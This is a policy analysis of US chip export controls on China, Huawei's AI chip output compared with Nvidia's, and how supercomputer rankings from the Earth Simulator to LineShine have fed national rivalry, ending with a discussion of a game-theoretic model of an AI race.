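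Unusually for a new flagship chip, Huawei's 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's arithmetic dies smaller because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. Taiwan's TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines stop SMIC from making circuits as fine as TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin.

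Making more memory in China won't be enough to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei relies on Chinese supplies, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures implies that Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia that year. Smuggling ten times China's own usable HBM would raise that to about 11 per cent. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

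Earlier forecasts have held up well so far. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated Huawei's output under what he called very aggressive assumptions. He assumed that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, equal to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's compute, and that this share would fall to 4 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI now also puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips and its 2026 share just below 4 per cent.

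Peak speed understates how useful Huawei's chips are for some work. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so a Chinese company that wants to run AI models for users may find Huawei's chips a reasonable buy if it can get them.

The clearest effect of the controls has been to worsen China's shortage of AI chips. McGuire says China brought in 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's stock at the end of 2025. China's share would probably have shrunk even without the controls as American companies ordered more, and Beijing might have limited purchases to protect Huawei. But even a tenth of Nvidia's output would have more than doubled China's stock in a year.

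### The rules in December 2026

Since January 2026, American companies have had a legal way to sell some powerful chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials used to refuse licences for these chips by default, and now decide case by case. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit just above it.

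Sellers can export the chips to China only if a laboratory in the United States tests them, the exports don't delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China don't exceed half of the number sold for use in the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

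Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been trivial, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was also rationing the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

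Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 80,000 chips. This is hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, which would have cost about $18 billion. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason. The January rule still stands, so licensed sales could resume.

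The bigger change came on November 19, when the government restricted renting chips as well as buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to non-American customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling.

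"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. That equals about 760 H100s or 300 B300s. At a quarter of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than six months to do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, so the limit is an obstacle to building a large model from scratch. It is a much smaller obstacle to reinforcement learning, because those chips could supply the 100,000 GPU-hours behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero in less than six days.

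The limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, which would be useless for one big training run but quite good for hundreds of small experiments. The government could count the sites together if it decided that they were linked, so whether this would work depends largely on how strictly the government judges such links.

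These limits don't cover distillation, because a company that trains on a rival's answers buys text rather than chips. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. American developers have done more. Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which can be used to extract a model's reasoning, and has separated its newer models from its older ones. American officials have warned that some kinds of distillation could violate intellectual property rights, according to International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

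### Should the United States tighten the controls?

McGuire argues for keeping the limits tight because computing power is the one part of AI in which the United States has a large advantage. He estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's newer figures support this, since three million H200s have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. But sales have been far below three million, partly because Beijing didn't want that many.

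Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the main case against the controls. He argues that they speed up China's own chip industry, and that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Technopolis News reports that in April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia would make a great deal of money from these sales, which is a reason to look for independent evidence for his argument.

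Beijing's conduct is evidence against Huang's claim about dependence. If the Chinese government limits imports to protect Huawei even when Washington allows sales, looser American rules won't make China dependent. A wish for self-reliance now seems to explain China's refusal to buy H20s better than McGuire's view that it was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because China kept rationing imports after it was offered the far better H200.

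Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, estimates how the compute installed in the United States would compare with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, under two policies Washington could choose. Under one, it makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers. Under the other, it enforces the new rules strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

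| Scenario | US-to-China ratio in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

A deal combined with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking gives the same ratio in 2030 as strict enforcement combined with fast growth. If Huang is right that controls make the difference between slow and fast growth, the two policies lead to the same result. But if controls have little effect on China's chipmaking, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a much larger advantage. Huawei's record suggests that controls have not sped up Chinese production very much so far, as Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips and SMIC still lacks the machines it needs.

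If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rough lag formula used earlier gives a lag of about ten months for a ratio of 7 and about 13 months for a ratio of 12. Strict enforcement would extend the US lead by roughly three months in 2027, and Chinese companies could run about 40 per cent fewer AI agents.

A three-month lead could matter a lot or very little, depending on how AI progresses. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe that AI systems may soon build their own successors, which would make even a short lead very valuable. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang expects such systems to be another step in ordinary progress, in which case a few months would matter about as much as they do now.

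Tighter controls also have drawbacks outside AI. China's Commerce Ministry said in November that the new rule violated the understanding between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. For now Beijing is holding back, and on November 24 it extended a pause on its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The threat is credible because China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies.

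Tightening the controls doesn't address the use of American chips to run Chinese models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, supports the new rule but points out that American cloud companies run Chinese open-weight models for customers. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of the next Chinese model while American chips help spread the current one.

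### What should count as evidence?

A machine's rank is a fair test of controls that targeted supercomputers. The US government blacklisted the Shenzhen centre to hold back Chinese supercomputing, and LineShine is strong evidence that the decision failed, or at best caused a delay. LineShine is much weaker evidence about the limits on AI chips, because 45,360 processors are too few to show whether China can make millions.

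For the AI rules, both sides should look first at the chip stock, counted by user so that it includes rented and smuggled chips. If supporters of strict enforcement are right, the ratio should rise towards Rhodium's 12 in 2027. If it stays around 6 or 7 although Washington is trying to enforce the rules, they should conclude that the rules don't work. If Huang and others are right that controls will create a strong Chinese competitor, Huawei's output should gain on Nvidia's. Epoch AI forecasts that it will be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory. Reaching 10 per cent without smuggling would be good evidence for their view, while staying near 1 per cent would count heavily against it, although Chinese chipmakers could still catch up in the 2030s.

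The lag between Chinese and American models is the measure closest to what both governments care about, but compute affects it only weakly and it has many other causes. It shrank in early 2026, after more than three years of controls, which counts against the promise some supporters made that controls would steadily widen it. A longer lag in 2027 would be harder to interpret, because new safeguards against distillation could also lengthen it and the expected three-month increase is small compared with the lag's usual swings. Because existing data centres have until February to get a licence and training takes months, few models released before the middle of 2027 will show the full effect of the rental rule.

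## How have compute rankings shaped national claims and rivalry?

Fast foreign supercomputers have helped increase American supercomputing budgets. A New York Times article, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*, reports that powerful machines in China and Japan have regularly led the Department of Energy and other agencies to push for more money. The benchmark scores behind these requests have been accurate, but the accompanying warnings of lost leadership have mostly been wrong.

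### "Computenik"

The biggest alarm came in April 2002, when the New York Times reported that Japan's new Earth Simulator had reached 35.6 teraflop/s. That was about as fast as the 20 fastest American computers combined, and the previous leader, ASCI White, had reached only seven. The article, which the computer scientist David Farber reposted as *Japanese Computer Is World's Fastest, as U.S. "Falls Back"* (2002), put the machine's cost at $350 million to $400 million over five years. Dongarra, who had announced the result, said "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands," comparing it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

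Farber was less worried. He thought that networks of many small computers might be much more powerful in the long run and make conventional supercomputers look obsolete. Today's AI clusters, which link thousands of commercial chips, are closer to those networks than to the Earth Simulator, which used custom processors.

On May 2 the head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science asked for a quick response to Japan's Earth Simulator, and two weeks later the department's computing advisers held a two-day meeting on the machine, according to Corones (2002), in *Earth Simulator Rapid Response*. In *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation*, the office then said that the United States had "lost the lead in climate science research". It estimated that climate programs ran 10 to 100 times faster on the Earth Simulator than on American machines. It also expected Japan to take over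 other fields in the same way, by building one very fast computer and recruiting the best scientists to use it, a strategy the office said it had invented.

The speed estimate was plausible because the Earth Simulator's fast memory suited climate programs, even though its lead on HPL was only fivefold. But the office was also asking for money, and its conclusion went further than its estimate. Leadership in climate science depends on models, data and researchers as well as computers, and American scientists were already preparing to run their own programs on the Japanese machine. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on 23 global climate models, of which seven were American and three Japanese.

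Japan didn't take over the other fields either. It had no No. 1 machine between 2004 and 2011, and work run on American machines won the main Gordon Bell Prize every year from 2005 to 2010. In *It's a Sign, Not a Race*, an October 2002 talk to the department's advisers, Dongarra (2002) expected the Earth Simulator to lead until an American weapons laboratory had a machine of 60 to 100 teraflop/s. BlueGene/L took first place in November 2004 with about 71 teraflop/s. IBM and the Livermore laboratory had announced in November 2001, before the Earth Simulator was running, that they would build BlueGene/L together.

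The alarm had a basis in American spending. MIT Technology Review noted that public funding for high-end computing research had been shrinking, and that private investment had dried up with it because the market was small. Network Computing's *U.S. Wins In Supercomputer Wars* reports that a National Research Council panel urged the government to spend $140 million a year on the field, nearly $100 million more than it was thought to be spending.

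Congress responded with the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which President George W. Bush signed on November 30, 2004, about three weeks after BlueGene/L had put the United States back in first place. The act authorised $165 million over three years, an average of $55 million a year, which was a little over half the increase the panel wanted. Congress still had to vote the money each year, because an authorisation only sets a ceiling.

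A more lasting result came in May 2004, when the department decided to build an open supercomputing centre for scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Oak Ridge machines have since headed 12 TOP500 lists. So the Earth Simulator probably strengthened American computing, even though the department was wrong about what Japan would do next.

### Tianhe-1A

The pattern was similar when China first led the list in November 2010. Tianhe-1A reached 2.57 petaflop/s, 46 per cent more than the American machine Jaguar. In his State of the Union address two months later, President Barack Obama mentioned that China had the world's fastest computer and said that this was "our generation's Sputnik moment". His next budget requested $126 million for exascale computing. The United States regained first place in June 2012 with Sequoia, which the government had announced in February 2009.

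Tianhe-1A got most of its speed from Nvidia chips and also used Intel processors, so the machine that worried Washington ran mainly on American technology. Rankings by country count a machine under the country where it is located, regardless of who designed its parts.

This time the fear of losing first place was justified, because Chinese machines topped ten TOP500 lists in a row from 2013 to 2017. But this did not give China the lead in AI. When the American machine Summit ended the run, *The U.S. Just Reclaimed the World's Fastest Supercomputer Mantle From China* (Morris, 2018) called the fastest supercomputer "a major metric of technological heft". That was truer then than it is now, since Summit was also the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019.

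### How each side presented LineShine

Chinese state media presented LineShine as a victory over sanctions and, more cautiously, as an AI machine. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) called the machine a breakthrough in combining supercomputing with "intelligent computing", the usual Chinese term for AI computing, and quoted an official saying it already ran large AI models. The next day, Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) said the result had made American restrictions ineffective.

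People's Daily recalled that in the 1980s, China had to keep imported high-performance computers in glass rooms while foreign staff held the keys and checked the data. This history helps explain why a Chinese-built machine at No. 1 means so much in China, whatever it can do for AI. The newspaper also reported that 22 applications had each run on more than 10 million of LineShine's cores, which is better evidence of the machine's usefulness than its rank.

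American reactions were calmer than in 2002. Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* (2026) had a warlike headline but quoted the TOP500's warning that no single number can show a system's overall performance. It also reported that LineShine has more than 13 million CPUs, about 300 times the actual number. The machine has 45,360 processors, which together contain more than 13 million cores.

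In the New York Times, Goodrich called LineShine impressive but said it couldn't "hold a candle" to American companies' AI supercomputers. Semafor's *Chinese supercomputer declared world's fastest* (2026) reports that the newspaper also argued China had overtaken the United States in at least a few sectors, and gives batteries and solar panels as the most obvious examples.

The White House announced the Genesis Mission, an American programme to speed up science with AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers, in November 2025. That was seven months before LineShine appeared on the list, so the programme was not a response to the machine's debut there. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, wrote about its funding a month after that debut. The programme aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026),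 in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Darío Gil, who runs it, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

### Three claims of leadership

*Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concluded from LineShine's rank that American restrictions "cannot halt China's progress" and that technological competition in general "cannot be won through containment and suppression". The evidence is one machine's HPL score, from a test that its owners ran and the TOP500's editors accepted.

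The editorial's conclusion is reasonable for supercomputers, and it could have made a stronger case. It describes a nine-year wait to regain first place, but China probably had the world's fastest scientific computer in 2021 and didn't submit it to the ranking. The editorial also wrongly says that nobody had built a top-ranked machine without AMD, Intel or Nvidia before. Japan's Fugaku and China's Sunway TaihuLight both reached first place with processors designed at home.

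The conclusion doesn't extend to AI. LineShine's score doesn't measure how many AI chips China can make, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The AI Futures Project argued in its 2025 forecast *Why America Wins* that America wins because it has most of the world's advanced AI chips. The forecast assumed a US share of about 75 per cent, and outside counts support a figure above 70 per cent. But it concluded that America would keep a lead of only a few months.

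Politicians tend to be less careful, and some treat an advantage in chips and a lead in AI as nearly the same thing. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, said November's restriction on renting chips would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) that America couldn't keep its leadership in AI unless the Commerce Department enforced its own controls. But the American share of compute was rising in early 2026 while the lead over Chinese models shrank. A 70 per cent share is good evidence that the United States can run far more AI than China, and weaker evidence about which country's next model will be better.

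OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its AI advantage if an "electron gap" with China persists. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States.

The figure is right, but it covers all electricity use in China, including industry and homes. China has plenty of power for AI chips but is short of the chips themselves. xAI's first Colossus cluster needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents would use about 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or a quarter of 1 per cent of its electricity. The American stock of about 16.5 million would use about 5 per cent of American electricity. Huawei's chips need more power for the same speed, but even if China's chips used twice as much power, they would take only half a per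 cent of its electricity.

OpenAI's warning is more convincing as a complaint about slow construction in the United States. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years, so American companies could end up with chips they can't power. OpenAI would benefit from faster construction, but that doesn't make its warning wrong. If China solved its chip shortage, its spare electricity would matter a great deal.

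### Why rivals count chips

Governments track compute partly because they can't examine models that haven't been publicly released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, a rival could have learned that OpenAI had a large cluster but couldn't have tested the model trained on it. Published model rankings can also miss the strongest model, because developers may restrict access, as Anthropic did when it made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations.

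Chips leave traces much earlier. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, customs offices record shipments, and satellites can photograph cooling equipment. Companies then need three to six months to install the chips and about three more to train a large model. Anyone who spots a new cluster early could therefore get at least six months' warning of what it might produce, and longer if the developer tests the model before release.

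The warning covers only what a country could do, because a satellite picture doesn't show whether a building is used to train a frontier model or recommend videos. Scientific supercomputers are also easier to miss than AI data centres. According to Dongarra, work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, three years before it appeared on the list. Its cabinets cover only about 333 square metres, and it draws about 42 megawatts, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimated for the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site.

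Even official counts are easy to misuse. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports a House committee's figure for approvals over six months. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal almost half of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. But approved chips may never ship. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were only about 80,000 chips in the quarter that ended in October.

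### A model of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a model in which rivals are often less safe when they know more about each other.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

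A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

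s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). The leader has to choose a safety level at which overtaking isn't worth it, which gives

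s = Δ / e

again up to 1. A leader that knows its rival is close behind therefore takes very few precautions.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the most risk. The table shows the chance of disaster in four examples, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
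|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The outcome is safest in every row when no team knows its own or its rivals' strength. Sharing information can still be safer than each team knowing only its own strength, as in the last row, where cutting corners gives a team a large advantage but the teams are less hostile.

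The result depends on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, all teams are equally hostile, and every precaution slows a team down. A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, objected to the assumption about precautions, arguing that teams have reasons to make their AI safe in at least some respects because it has to work in the real world. If so, some of a team's safety work would not slow it down. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to failures that customers would notice, and less to rare disasters that appear only after the race is over.

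The model also doesn't let teams make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder. This omission seems to me the biggest limit on the result, because two governments that agreed to slow down would each want to count the other's chips. Better information has also calmed a rivalry before. After Sputnik, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" until satellite pictures in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared. Even so, the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

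A compute ranking gives rivals much less information than they have in the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 AI race model, where every team knows the others' capabilities. They wrote that AI researchers had a clear idea of their resources but not of how hard AI was, so the researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Researchers know more now, but a chip count still measures only resources. A government that treats it as a measure of capability may act on a gap that doesn't exist.

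### What happens when a ranking misleads

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams' information is accurate, but their rule for the public case can still give a rough idea of what mistakes would do, for example with two teams that have an enmity of 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.6, it should choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a misleading ranking convinces it that the gap is only 0.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent, although it would have won at the higher level. A country that treats every foreign No. 1 machine as a Sputnik moment risks making this mistake.

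Underestimating a rival can instead make disaster less likely but cause the leader to lose the race. Suppose the real gap is 0.2, but the leader believes it is 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rival that knows the real gap can win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Had the leader known the real gap, it would have accepted an 80 per cent chance. Governments usually care a great deal about losing, so they may prefer to overestimate rivals, which is the more dangerous error in this model.

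U.S. officials who look only at chip counts could underestimate China, because its models have trailed American ones by less time than one would expect from the compute ratio.

Mistaking a simulation machine for an AI machine overstates a country's AI capacity. By HPL score, LineShine is 21 per cent ahead of the best American machine on the list, but at the low precision AI uses, it has about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the largest American AI data centre. Most of the experts whom journalists asked explained this difference, and there is no public evidence that LineShine's debut led any AI company to cut its safety work.

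LineShine's ranking led to at least one policy proposal. Goodrich told the New York Times that the United States should tighten controls on exporting and manufacturing CPUs for the Chinese market, and called the current rules a loophole. The manufacturing controls matter more, because LineShine already uses Chinese processors and export limits would do little about it. The LX2 is a poor target for slowing Chinese AI because it is much slower than AI chips at low precision. The proposal is easier to defend as a way to slow weapons research, since LineShine is strongest at FP64, and for the same reason it would be a mistake to dismiss the machine because it is weak at AI.
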